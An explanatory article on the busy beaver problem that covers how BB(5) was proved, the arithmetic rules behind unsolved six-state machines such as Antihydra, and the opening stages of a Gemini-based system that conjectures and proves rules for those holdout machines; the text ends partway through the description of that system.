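# The Gemini-based system that found and proved rules for eleven open Turing machines

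## Turing machines, the halting problem and the busy beaver numbers

In October, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) that a system built on Google's Gemini language models had found exact arithmetic rules for the behaviour of eleven small abstract computers. The system also proved those rules in a form that software can check. Nobody had documented an analysis of the eleven machines before, and it is still unknown whether any of them ever stops running.

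The machines come from the busy beaver problem, which is to find the longest time a program of a given size can run before it stops. The mathematician Tibor Radó posed it in 1962, and a small group of professionals and amateurs has worked on it ever since.

### Reading a machine's code

The programs are Turing machines, the model of computation that Alan Turing devised in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. It is in one of a fixed number of states, labelled A, B, C and so on. At each step the machine looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head by one cell, and the next state. In the busy beaver problem, every machine starts in state A on a blank tape, with a 0 in every cell. A machine's configuration consists of its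 tape contents, head position and state.

Researchers write the whole table on one line. Here is the first of the eleven machines in the October paper:

`1RB1LD_1RC0RA_1LA1RE_0LA0LB_0RB1RF_---1RD`

The underscores separate the instructions for the six states, A to F. In each group, the first three characters apply when the head reads 0 and the last three when it reads 1. In state A, for example, if the machine reads 0, it writes 1, moves right and enters state B (`1RB`). If it reads 1, it leaves the 1 in place, moves left and enters state D (`1LD`). The three dashes under state F mark a missing instruction, and the machine halts if it reaches one. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that older codes have `1RZ` in that place.

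This machine can enter state F only from state E, when it reads a 1. It therefore halts only if it is ever in state E reading a 1 with a 0 in the next cell to the right, and nobody knows whether this happens.

A two-state machine is small enough to run by hand. Take `1RB1LB_1LA---`, and number the cells so that the head starts over cell 0.

| Step | State | Reads | Instruction | Cells −2 to 1 afterwards | Head afterwards |
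|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1RB | 0 0 1 0 | cell 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1LA | 0 0 1 1 | cell 0 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1LB | 0 0 1 1 | cell −1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1LA | 0 1 1 1 | cell −2 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 1RB | 1 1 1 1 | cell −1 |
| 6 | B | 1 | none: halt | 1 1 1 1 | cell −1 |

The halting step counts by convention, so the run takes six steps. No two-state machine that halts takes longer, though four others also take six.

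### Why no program can compute the numbers

Many machines never halt, and for some this is obvious. If the first instruction is `0RA`, the machine writes a 0, moves right, finds another 0 and repeats this forever. Other machines run for a long time with no visible pattern. Simulation alone cannot settle whether they halt, because a machine still running after a billion steps might stop on the next one.

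Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a machine will halt or run forever. In modern terms, suppose a program D could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. A second program could then take any program's code, use D to check whether that program halts when given its own code as input, and loop forever if it does or stop if it does not. Given its own code, this second program would halt if and only if it did not halt, so D cannot exist.

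Radó wanted a plainer example of something no program can compute. He sorted machines by their number of states. For any n there are only finitely many n-state tables, so among the ones that halt from a blank tape some machine takes the longest. BB(n) is the number of steps it takes. (The same definition with m symbols in place of two gives BB(n, m). Blanchard and colleagues write S(n), because BB once stood for a related count of the 1s left on the tape.)

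Anyone who knows BB(n) for a particular n can determine whether any n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps. If the machine is still running after that, it will run forever, because BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes.

If a program could compute BB(n) for every n, we could decide whether any n-state machine halts by computing BB(n) and running the machine for that many steps. Turing's theorem rules this out, so no such program exists. His theorem concerns programs with an input, while these machines start on a blank tape, but it still applies because a machine can use a few extra states to write the input onto the tape first.

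An upper bound on BB(n) would work as well as the exact value for deciding whether n-state machines halt. Therefore, no program can compute a function that stays above BB(n) for all large n.

Uncomputability is a property of the whole sequence and does not by itself rule out proving any particular value, though some values are very hard to prove. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so proving the value of BB(25) would require settling the conjecture. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the usual foundation of mathematics. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if those axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that this machine runs forever, and so they cannot prove the value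 of BB(748).

### The known values and the record for six states

Apart from the trivial BB(1) = 1, mathematicians have established four values.

| States | BB(n) | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | Radó, 1962 |
| 3 | 21 | Shen Lin and Radó, published 1965 |
| 4 | 107 | Allen Brady, completed 1974, published 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | the Busy Beaver Challenge, 2024 |

Radó thought the four-state case "entirely hopeless". Brady solved it, but predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. A team has since proved that value and, acknowledging the earlier predictions, predicts that BB(6) will stay unproved.

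For six states there is only a lower bound, which comes from the longest-running machine that anyone has shown to halt. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the present champion dates from June 2025, and its discoverer is an anonymous contributor who goes by mxdys. The bound is

BB(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10

The double arrow stands for a tower of powers. 10↑↑2 is 10 to the 10th power, or ten billion. 10↑↑3 is 10 to the ten-billionth power, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and 10↑↑4 has far more digits than the universe has atoms. The record combines three towers and is read from the right. The first, 10↑↑8.10, lies between a tower of eight tens and a tower of nine. Its value is the height of a second tower of tens, whose value is the height of the third. The record is the value of that third tower.

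Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* explains a weaker but simpler form of the bound, 2↑↑↑5. The triple arrow repeats the double arrow just as the double arrow repeats exponentiation, so 2↑↑↑5 equals 2↑↑(2↑↑(2↑↑(2↑↑2))). The innermost bracket equals 4, the next equals 65,536, and the values after that are too large to write in ordinary notation.

In 2007 the record runtime was a number with nearly 3,000 digits, which fits on a sheet of paper. By 2022 it was a power tower of 15 tens. On 16 June 2025 mxdys announced a machine whose runtime is a power tower of more than ten million tens. Nine days later mxdys announced the current champion, which runs even longer.

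No computer has run that champion until it halts, and none ever will. Its discoverer proved general rules for how its configurations change over long stretches, and the estimate of its runtime comes from those rules. The rules in the October paper are of the same broad kind, but they have not led to an answer.

### How the Busy Beaver Challenge settled BB(5)

Proving that BB(n) equals some number B requires a machine that halts after exactly B steps and a proof that every other n-state machine either halts within B steps or never halts. For five states, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock, two programmers in Berlin, found a machine in 1989 that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but the proof about the other machines took another 35 years.

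Each of the ten entries in a five-state table can be one of 20 instructions or blank, so there are 21^10 (nearly 17 trillion) possible tables. Most are redundant. If a machine begins with `0RA`, it never uses its other nine entries, so it behaves the same however they are filled in. Renaming the states other than A doesn't change a machine's behavior either, and swapping left and right gives a mirror image with the same runtime.

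Brady's method of the 1960s avoids the duplicates by filling in each table only as needed. The program starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a missing instruction. It then makes one copy of the machine for each way of filling that gap, naming new states in a fixed order, and repeats the process on every copy. If a machine never halts, it never reaches its remaining gaps, so the branch ends there. For five states this leaves 181,385,789 machines, a reduction by a factor of about 92,000.

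A decider is a program that takes a machine and returns one of three verdicts in finite time: halts, never halts, or unknown. The third verdict is unavoidable, since a decider that never returned it would solve the halting problem. Researchers run a series of deciders, each on the machines the previous ones left undecided. A machine is called a holdout if nobody has yet proved whether it halts.

The team behind the proof formed around the Busy Beaver Challenge, or bbchallenge, an online community that the graduate student Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Most contributors had no academic post. The final proof disposed of the machines as follows, in the figures of Blanchard and colleagues:

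| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Loop detection, including machines that halt early | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets from short strings around the head | 6,005,142 |
| Closed sets from repeated blocks | 6,577 |
| Simulation to the end, up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Certificates found beforehand and stored in the proof | 40 |
| Reduction to an equivalent machine already settled | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

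Loop detection accounts for about 97 percent. The decider records the state and the symbol read at every step and looks for the same sequence twice in a row. If the head starts both repetitions in the same place, the machine is stuck in a loop. If the head starts both at the same outer edge of the visited tape, with only zeros beyond, the machine is repeating itself while drifting along the tape. In either case, it will never halt.

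Nearly all the other deciders use the same argument to prove that a machine never halts. They find a set of configurations that contains the starting configuration, contains no halting configuration, and is closed, meaning that one step from any member leads to a member. The machine starts in the set and cannot leave it, so it never reaches a halting configuration.

The machine `1RB---_1RA---`, which halts if it ever reads a 1, is a simple example of the argument. The proof uses the set of all configurations in which the head's cell and every cell to its right hold 0. The starting configuration, a blank tape, is in this set. From any configuration in the set, the machine reads a 0, writes a 1 and moves right onto another 0 with only zeros beyond it, so it stays in the set. No configuration in the set has the head over a 1, so the machine runs forever. Allowing anything to the left of the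 head makes the set much larger than necessary, but also makes the check easy.

A decider has to find such a set automatically. The most productive decider keeps only the state, the symbol under the head and a few cells on either side. Suppose it keeps three cells on each side, and the machine is in state B reading 0, with 011 to the left and 100 to the right. Under the instruction `1RC`, the head writes 1 and moves right. The three cells on the left become 111, the head reads 1, and the right side becomes 00 followed by a cell from outside the old window. The decider fills that cell in every way consistent with the right-hand strings it has already recorded. If those include 000 and 001, it adds both cases to its list.

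The method continues until it finds nothing new, and it must eventually stop because only finitely many short strings exist. If the final list contains no missing instruction, the machine never halts. If it contains one, the result is "unknown", because the list may include situations that the real machine never reaches. With some refinements, this crude method settled 99.89 percent of the non-halting machines that loop detection had left.

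### The thirteen machines that needed their own proofs

The deciders left thirteen machines unresolved. Georgi Georgiev, a Bulgarian computer scientist, had already noticed all of them. In 2003 he posted a list of 43 holdouts under the name Skelet. His program might have come close to settling BB(5) by itself, but it was 6,000 lines of uncommented code that other researchers found impenetrable, according to Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits*.

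Five of the thirteen keep three numbers on the tape in a fixed linear relation and would halt only if the relation broke. Another five run two binary counters side by side and would halt if a counter overflowed at the wrong moment. The remaining three each work differently. Skelet #10 counts in sums of Fibonacci numbers at both ends of the tape. Skelet #1 enters an ordinary drifting loop, but only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, and the loop takes 8,468,569,863 steps to repeat, so no step-by-step loop detector would have found it.

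Skelet #17 was the last machine to be solved. It maintains a growing list of whole numbers and would halt only if the first two were both zero and all the rest were even. Chris Xu, then a graduate student, needed a whole paper to prove that this never happens, and the formal version of the proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

A machine that never halts can be very similar to one that halts after an enormous number of steps. The five double counters run forever, but in May 2025 the student Katelyn Doucette found a six-state machine of the same type that halts, with what was then the second-longest known runtime.

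### What Rocq checked, and what a proof assistant guarantees

A proof covering 181 million cases is easy to doubt. Brady's published proof for four states ended with a batch of machines that he had examined on long printouts and judged, "to the author's satisfaction", to run forever. The Busy Beaver Challenge at first planned to guard against mistakes by having independent contributors reprogram every decider. Then some members began rewriting individual arguments for Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. On 10 May 2024, mxdys announced that the whole proof was finished in Coq.

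The Coq proof is nearly 38,000 lines long, including the imported proofs. Coq also enumerates all 181 million machines and runs the deciders, so readers don't have to trust an outside list of machines. The check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a version in Lean, the proof assistant that Dos Santos and colleagues used, followed in July 2026.

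A proof assistant is a programming language for stating definitions, theorems and proofs, together with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. If the checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, regardless of the proof's length or who or what wrote it. However, the checker cannot verify that the definitions mean what a reader thinks they mean. If the definition of "halts" were wrong, for example, it could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The author may also have assumed an extra axiom, and the checker could contain a bug. People therefore still have to check what was proved and what was assumed, but this takes far less reading than the full proof. For BB(5), they need to read a 121-line file with the main statement and its definitions, plus one widely accepted axiom, that two functions are equal if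 they agree everywhere. Coq specialists also reviewed the proof to check that it did not exploit a bug in Coq. For the eleven new machines, Dos Santos and colleagues read the final Lean statements, including the machine definitions and the starting configurations.

### The holdouts that remain for six states

For six states, the same procedure produces a tree of about 33 billion machines. Deciders and some 2,000 individual proofs had reduced these to roughly 1,200 holdouts by the time Blanchard and colleagues wrote. Dos Santos and colleagues started from a later list of 1,094 holdouts compiled by mxdys.

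Counts like these depend on which machines are treated as the same. The enumeration removes renamings and mirror images, but machines with different tables can still behave the same way after some initial steps. For example, Dos Santos and colleagues list `1RB0LD_1LC0RA_1RA1LB_1LA1LE_1RF0LC_---0RE` and `1RB1LC_1RC0LD_1LA0RB_1LB1LE_1RF0LA_---0RE` as equivalent. The second is the first started in state C, with the letters changed to match, so deciding whether one halts also decides it for the other. According to BusyBeaverWiki, mxdys's list held 1,303 machines on 30 October 2026, or 608 after merging equivalent ones. Volunteers have run all of them for at least ten trillion steps without seeing one halt. For some, the obstacle to an answer is an open question in arithmetic.

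## Machines whose halting depends on an open arithmetic question

In 1937, Lothar Collatz devised a procedure that starts with any positive whole number. It halves the number if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, then repeats this step on the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. People have checked all numbers up to at least 2 billion trillion without finding an exception, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

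The five-state champion turns out to run a similar procedure. The journalist Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, describes a 1993 proof by the mathematician Pascal Michel that the machine's 47,176,870 steps amount to a short calculation. It starts with x = 0 and divides x by 3. If the remainder is 0, x becomes (5x + 18)/3. If the remainder is 1, x becomes (5x + 22)/3. If the remainder is 2, the machine halts. The values of x are

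0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1584, 2646, 4416, 7366, 12284,

and 12,284 leaves a remainder of 2. Since a third of all numbers do so, a typical starting value would last about three rounds. This one lasts fifteen.

Busy Beaver hunters call such rules Collatz-like because the remainder selects which update to apply. Shawn Ligocki, a veteran of the search, explained in a comment on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2025 post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the recent six-state record holders follow the same plan, with faster growth between tests. The five-state champion multiplies before each test, the 2022 record holder exponentiates, and the current champion builds a power tower.

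The Collatz conjecture concerns every starting number, but a busy beaver machine starts on a blank tape, so only one starting number matters. Under the original Collatz rule, a single number is easy to check by calculating until 1 appears. Sequences that seem never to end are harder to settle. For example, if the rule for odd numbers is 5x + 1 and the starting number is 7, the values appear to grow forever, but nobody has proved it.

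### Repeated blocks and the discovery of Bigfoot

A Turing machine's table contains no arithmetic, so the numbers come from the tape. Long-running machines often leave long blocks of repeated symbols, which researchers record by length, writing 1^8 for eight 1s. Suppose a machine in state A has the instruction `1RA` for reading a 1. Its head then crosses a block of n 1s from left to right in n steps without changing it, so researchers can follow the machine without giving n a value.

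The machine might take several crossings, plus a few steps at the ends of the blocks, to remove two 1s from one block and add three to its neighbour. If it repeats this until the first block runs out, the second ends up about 3/2 times as long as the first was. If the first block's length was odd, a single 1 is left over, and this can change what the machine does next. The machine can multiply, divide and take remainders in this way.

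In October 2023 these methods led to Bigfoot, a machine with three states and three symbols that nobody could settle. A contributor called savask posted the behaviour of the machine, `1RB2RA1LC_2LC1RB2RB_---2LA1LA`, on the bbchallenge Discord server on 14 October, and Ligocki worked out its rules within two days. At certain moments its tape holds *a* copies of the pair 12, then 2*b* ones, then 2*c* ones, with the head between the last two blocks. The rules, given in BusyBeaverWiki's *Bigfoot*, depend on the remainder when *b* is divided by 6. In this table, *k* is the quotient.

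| Remainder of b | Change in a | New b | New c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 8k + c − 1 | 2 |
| 1 | +1 | 8k + c − 1 | 3 |
| 2 | −1, or halt if a = 0 | 8k + c + 3 | 2 |
| 3 | none | 8k + c + 1 | 5 |
| 4 | +1 | 8k + c + 3 | 2 |
| 5 | none | 8k + c + 5 | 3 |

From a blank tape, Bigfoot reaches (a, b, c) = (2, 1, 2) after 69 steps, then (3, 1, 3), (4, 2, 3), (3, 6, 2), (3, 9, 2) and (3, 11, 5). It halts only if a is 0 when b leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 6. Two of the six possible remainders raise a and only one lowers it, so if all six are about equally common, a should drift upwards. After 24 million applications of the rules, a had reached 3,999,888.

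Ligocki (2023) announced the result in *BB(3, 3) is Hard* and pointed out that nobody can find BB(3, 3) without solving this problem. He proposed calling such machines Cryptids, after legendary creatures like Bigfoot, because people have strong suspicions about whether they halt but no proof. In May 2024 the contributor Iijil rebuilt Bigfoot as a seven-state machine with the usual two symbols, so finding BB(7) also requires solving this problem.

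### Antihydra's three rules

The obstacle reached six states a month later. On 28 June 2024 mxdys reported a machine with seemingly random behaviour, and another contributor, Racheline, soon found its rules. They resemble those of Hydra, a machine with two states and five symbols that Daniel Yuan had discovered in May, so the new machine became Antihydra:

`1RB1RA_0LC1LE_1LD1LC_1LA0LB_1LF1RE_---0RA`

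The notation A(a, b) denotes the configuration with a ones, a single 0 and then b ones on an otherwise blank tape, where the machine is in state E and the head is on the first 0 after the last 1. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* derives the rules from one repeated sequence of steps. Partway through the sequence, the head is on a single 0, with m ones to its left and n ones to its right. At the start, m equals b and n is zero.

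1. In state E the machine fills the gap with a 1, steps left, and state F turns the 1 there into a 0. The gap has moved one cell to the left.
2. The head crosses all the 1s to the right of the gap in state A and adds another at the far end.
3. It comes back in state C, fills the gap, and opens a new one a cell further left. Three more steps bring the head onto the new gap, in state E again.

The gap has now moved two cells to the left and the right-hand block has grown at its far end, so m has fallen by 2 and n has risen by 3. The whole pass takes 2n + 12 steps. If b was even, the passes stop when two 1s remain to the left of the gap, and the machine then adds two 1s to the block of length a. If b was odd, the passes stop when three 1s remain, and the machine then removes one 1 from the block of length a. If that block is already empty, the machine is in state F reading a 0, for which it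 has no instruction, so it halts.

With b written as 2k or 2k + 1, for k at least 1, the rules are:

- A(a, 2k) → A(a + 2, 3k + 2), in 2a + 3k² + 12k + 11 steps
- A(a + 1, 2k + 1) → A(a, 3k + 3), in 3k² + 12k + 5 steps
- A(0, 2k + 1) → halt, in 3k² + 9k − 1 steps

Antihydra reaches A(0, 4) eleven steps after starting on a blank tape. From there only the rules matter.

| Configuration | b | Steps to the next configuration | Steps since the start |
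|---|---|---|---|
| A(0, 4) | even | 47 | 11 |
| A(2, 8) | even | 111 | 58 |
| A(4, 14) | even | 250 | 169 |
| A(6, 23) | odd | 500 | 419 |
| A(5, 36) | even | 1,209 | 919 |
| A(7, 56) | even | 2,713 | 2,128 |
| A(9, 86) | even | 6,092 | 4,841 |

Each even b adds 2 to a and each odd b subtracts 1, so Antihydra halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd values as even ones. Adding 4 to every b simplifies the problem without changing which values are odd. The sequence becomes 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and so on, where each term is 3/2 times the one before, rounded down. Hydra uses the same rule but starts from 3, and it halts if there are ever more than twice as many even values as odd ones.

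### Why hunters expect Antihydra to run forever

The rule for this sequence doesn't seem to favour odd numbers over even ones. If a coin flip chose each parity, the count a would follow a random walk, going up by 2 or down by 1 with equal chances, and the machine would halt if the walk ever reached −1.

Let p(n) be the chance that this happens from a = n. After one flip the walk is at n − 1 or n + 2, so

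p(n) = ½ p(n − 1) + ½ p(n + 2).

Substituting p(n) = rⁿ gives r³ − 2r + 1 = 0, whose solutions are 1, about 0.618 and about −1.618. The chance must equal 1 at n = −1 and shrink towards zero as n grows, so p(n) = 0.618^(n+1).

The formula gives a coin-flipping Antihydra a 62 percent chance of halting from a = 0. The real machine begins with three even values, which raise a to 6 and lower the chance to 3.4 percent. Volunteers have since applied the rules 2^38 times, about 275 billion, and a has passed 2^37. With a that large, the formula puts the chance of ever halting at less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

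The community calls such a conclusion "probvious", a blend of "probabilistic" and "obvious". According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Probvious*, the mathematician John Conway introduced the term in a 2013 article, for sequences under another Collatz-like rule that seem certain to grow forever.

However, the parities are not random. The starting value 8 determines all of them, and nobody has proved that an enormous surplus of odd values cannot occur somewhere beyond the simulated range. Apart from a shift by one, the terms are K × (3/2)ⁿ rounded down, for a constant K that depends on the starting value. Their parities therefore depend on the fractional parts of multiples of (3/2)ⁿ, which are notoriously difficult to study. Kurt Mahler asked whether any positive number ξ keeps the fractional part of ξ × (3/2)ⁿ below one half for every n, and that question is also still open. Even a proof that odd and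 even values balance in the long run would not quite be enough, because the machine needs only one sufficiently extreme stretch to halt. The proof would also have to establish a point after which such a stretch is impossible.

Brubaker explains that Antihydra does not exactly encode the Collatz conjecture, although people sometimes say it does, and that solving either problem would not automatically solve the other. But the two look hard for similar reasons, so a technique that worked on one would be promising for the other.

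By August 2026 the community recognised 18 six-state Cryptids. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists eight of them as probviously running forever and nine as probviously halting. The second group includes Lucy's Moonlight, which Racheline found in March 2025 and whose rules amount to an endless series of trials, each with the same fixed chance of halting. The remaining machine has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of settling into a drifting loop. Simulation might someday settle a machine that halts, if its run is short enough to compute, but if hunters are right that Antihydra runs forever, only a proof can settle it.

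Some of these machines count odd and even numbers, but Space Needle generates a growing sequence and halts only if it reaches a power of 2. In September 2026, the contributor Seiji extended the computation to 100 million terms, according to BusyBeaverWiki. The last term is 94,125,050 binary digits long, and no term was divisible by a power of 2 higher than 2^25.

### What Conway proved about Collatz-like rules

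In 1972, Conway considered all rules of the Collatz type, with any divisor and any choice of updates, and proved that no algorithm can take an arbitrary rule and starting number and determine whether the sequence ever reaches 1. His proof turns computer programs into such rules. A program that works with a few counters can store them in one whole number as the exponents of different primes, so 2³ × 3⁵ holds the counts 3 and 5. Multiplying by 3/2 subtracts one from the first counter and adds one to the second, and the remainder after dividing by the rule's divisor shows which counters are empty. An algorithm for all Collatz-like rules would therefore solve the halting problem.

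The theorem rules out a single method that works for the whole family, but it has no direct consequence for any particular member. The five-state champion, for example, is a member, and its sequence ends after fourteen updates. For any single machine, either a program that prints "halts" or one that prints "never halts" gives the correct answer, but no one has proved which is correct for Antihydra. Dos Santos and colleagues also note that Conway's theorem does not show that any particular Cryptid is impossible to settle from the usual axioms of mathematics.

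### Whether small machines escape the axioms of set theory

Those axioms are ZFC, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms together with the axiom of choice, which makes no difference to what one can prove about halting. If Antihydra halts, ZFC can prove it, because a complete record of the run is a proof. So ZFC could fail to settle the question only if the machine runs forever. If ZFC is consistent, it also cannot prove that it fails to settle the question. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof that ZFC leaves some statement unproved would also show that ZFC is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent ZFC cannot prove its own consistency.

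The known machines that escape ZFC are all designed for the purpose. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit example, with 7,910 states. Whether it halts depends on a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman, who says that ZFC cannot settle the statement but has not published a proof. The later, smaller machines, including the 748-state one, search for a contradiction in the axioms themselves. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* traces the history, from which these are the main stages:

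| Date | States | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2024 | 643 | Rohan Ridenour |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

Aaronson was still quoting the 643-state bound in June 2025. In September 2026 Mira announced machines with 387, 314 and then 256 states, which she had found with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to BusyBeaverWiki, a formal proof was still in progress at the end of that month, and the wiki's history omits those three machines. The 254-state version two weeks later has a Rocq proof, which Jeff Ketchersid wrote with Anthropic's Claude. The two machines smaller than that also have Rocq proofs.

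On 16 November, a contributor used GPT-6 Astra to find a still smaller machine, with 192 states, that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, contains a contradiction. theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention to it on Mastodon. The machine does not lower the bound for ZFC, because ZFC can prove that New Foundations is consistent and hence that the machine runs forever.

ZFC therefore stops determining the busy beaver numbers somewhere between BB(6) and BB(215). The upper figure mostly reflects how compactly people and AI systems can program a search for contradictions, and the true threshold may be far lower. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms cannot settle BB(20). After the huge new bounds on BB(6) in June 2025, he suggested that the axioms might already fail at 7, 8 or 9 states. When a reader asked why large numbers should bear on the question,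 he replied, "Truthfully I have no idea", but felt he should lower his guess. Nobody has evidence that ZFC cannot settle whether Antihydra or any other six-state Cryptid halts, and Dos Santos and colleagues call the idea speculative.

### What counts as a Cryptid

The wiki defines a Cryptid as a machine whose behaviour follows completely from a relatively simple mathematical rule that belongs to a class of unsolved and "presumed hard" problems. It notes that both "simple" and "hard" are matters of judgment. Dos Santos and colleagues don't require the rule to belong to such a class. They count any holdout as a Cryptid if it has an exact, compact mathematical description and nobody has determined whether its trajectory reaches a halting condition. They acknowledge that this is broader than the community's usage, and call their eleven machines Cryptids only provisionally.

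A new arithmetic problem may be unsolved simply because few people have tried it. The Beaver Math Olympiad is the community's list of machines restated as mathematical problems. On 1 August 2026 mxdys added a ninth problem, BMO9, and by 24 September it was no longer on the list of holdouts.

The first problem, BMO1, is harder to classify. Its exact rules have a Lean proof, and the machine behaves chaotically. It is plainly a Cryptid under the broader definition, but the wiki leaves it out because nobody has connected it to a known open problem.

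BMO1 was one of the machines that prompted a long discussion, which began on the Discord server on 22 August and is summarised on BusyBeaverWiki. The contributor person89 asked what should qualify as a Cryptid. One test case was a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, so the machine never halts, but person89 thought it should still count in some sense because the proof is so long and technical. Ligocki observed that the only widely accepted Cryptids rely on Collatz-like randomness, and suggested treating the label as a spectrum, with Fermat's Last Theorem as an easier kind.

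Ligocki was reluctant to include the smallest unsolved polynomial equations, which people have not spent much effort on. Members settled on the name "energy vampire" for x³ + y³ + z³ = 114 instead, because they expect a solution to exist but finding it may take enormous computing power. Ligocki also did not want to include Skelet #1 and #17, two of the hardest five-state machines, because their halting conditions have no simple restatement and no link to a famous problem.

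The spectrum seems the most sensible of these proposals. A sharp definition needs a cutoff for how hard a problem must be, and for most of these problems the only evidence of hardness is how many people have failed to solve them. With a spectrum, though, readers can't learn much about how difficult the machines are from a count of Cryptids unless they know which definition was used.

### Accelerations without AI

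Whatever their status, exact rules are useful for running a machine faster. A set of rules that replaces many single steps with one arithmetic update is called an acceleration. In Antihydra, the number of steps that each rule replaces grows with the square of b. Volunteers have computed 2^38 applications of the rules, after which b has about 48 billion decimal digits, so no computer could have reached that point one step at a time.

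The rules can often be sped up further. The mathematician Greg Kuperberg wrote a short program for Hydra and Antihydra that uses the fact that the last t binary digits of a number determine the next t parities. The program splits off those digits, applies t updates to them, and adds 3^t times the rest of the number. It splits the short part the same way, so the work grows almost in proportion to the number of updates.

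People found Antihydra's rules by studying its tape, but ordinary programs can find many simpler accelerations. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock, who discovered the five-state champion, developed an early technique. Their program divides the tape into blocks of a fixed length, say three cells. When the head enters a block, the program runs the machine until the head leaves, the machine halts or a configuration repeats. It stores the result, so the next time the head enters a block with the same contents, in the same state and from the same side, the program looks up the result instead of simulating the steps again.

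Harland (2026), in *Analysing Busy Beaver Machines (or How to Find Ossified Ocelots)*, notes that the best block length varies from machine to machine, and that each lookup replaces a fixed number of steps, so the speed improves only by a constant factor. Larger gains require storing repeated blocks with exponents and proving rules in which the exponents are variables. One six-state machine halts after about 10^36,536 steps with the tape in the form 1(110)^X 11, where X has 18,268 digits. The tape would not fit in the universe if written out cell by cell, but it takes only a few pages with an exponent.

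Harland's method looks for a pattern in a machine's run and then derives what he calls a "shape computation", which proves that the pattern holds for every value of the exponents. The program can then use the result as a single transition. He also proves that, for computations of this kind, the number of steps grows as the square of the output's size, which earlier researchers had only observed. Antihydra's step counts, which include a 3k² term, show the same relation. Harland tried an initial implementation on 240 machines.

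Volunteers have used similar tools to settle holdouts. In August 2026, a contributor called prurq followed four six-state machines until they halted and confirmed at least one of the results with an accelerated simulator by mxdys. The same month, mxdys listed 86 machines that one of the community's deciders could easily accelerate.

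## How the system finds patterns and conjectures rules

The main pipeline of Dos Santos and colleagues first guesses rules from examples of what a machine does, then tries to prove them. Harland's program instead derives an acceleration from the machine's instructions, so every rule it finds comes with a proof. In the Dos Santos pipeline, an ordinary program runs the machine and sorts its tapes by shape. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then looks for a formula that leads from one tape to the next of the same shape.

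### From five million steps to a hundred patterns

The program runs each machine for 5 million steps from a blank tape and records the full configuration at every step. Its simulator is adapted from one by Shawn and Terry Ligocki. This is a very short run by the standards of the field. According to BusyBeaverWiki, a simulator by the contributor vonhust averages 2 billion steps a second, so it would finish this run in about a 400th of a second. Volunteers have run the six-state holdouts two million times as far. But a fast simulator only has to keep the latest configuration, while this program has to store and compress all 5 million configurations.

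Compression turns a string of symbols into blocks with repeat counts. At one point Antihydra's tape contains the symbols 11011111111, with the machine in state E and the head on the cell just to their right. The program writes this as 1^2 0 1^8 E>, where the arrow shows which way the head faces. This is the configuration A(2, 8) from Antihydra's rules.

There are usually several ways to cut a tape into blocks. The program treats the two sides of the head separately and works inwards from the outer end of each. At each point, it takes every string of up to eight symbols that starts there and counts how many times in a row the string occurs. It divides that count by the string's length to get a score, then picks the string with the highest score. In 01010101, for example, the string 01 occurs four times and scores 4/2 = 2, while 0101 occurs twice and scores 2/4 = 0.5, so the program writes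 (01)^4. If nothing repeats, it takes a single symbol and moves on.

Taking as many copies as possible can spoil the next block. Dos Santos and colleagues give the example 1111110101010. The best string at the start is 1, which occurs six times. After that comes 01 three times, with a 0 left over:

1^6 (01)^3 0

Before settling on a block, the program therefore checks what would happen if it took one copy fewer. After five 1s, the rest of the tape is 10101010, so the result is

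1^5 (10)^4

The first two blocks now cover all 13 symbols instead of 12, and the program chooses this version. The program never looks more than one block ahead or drops more than one copy.

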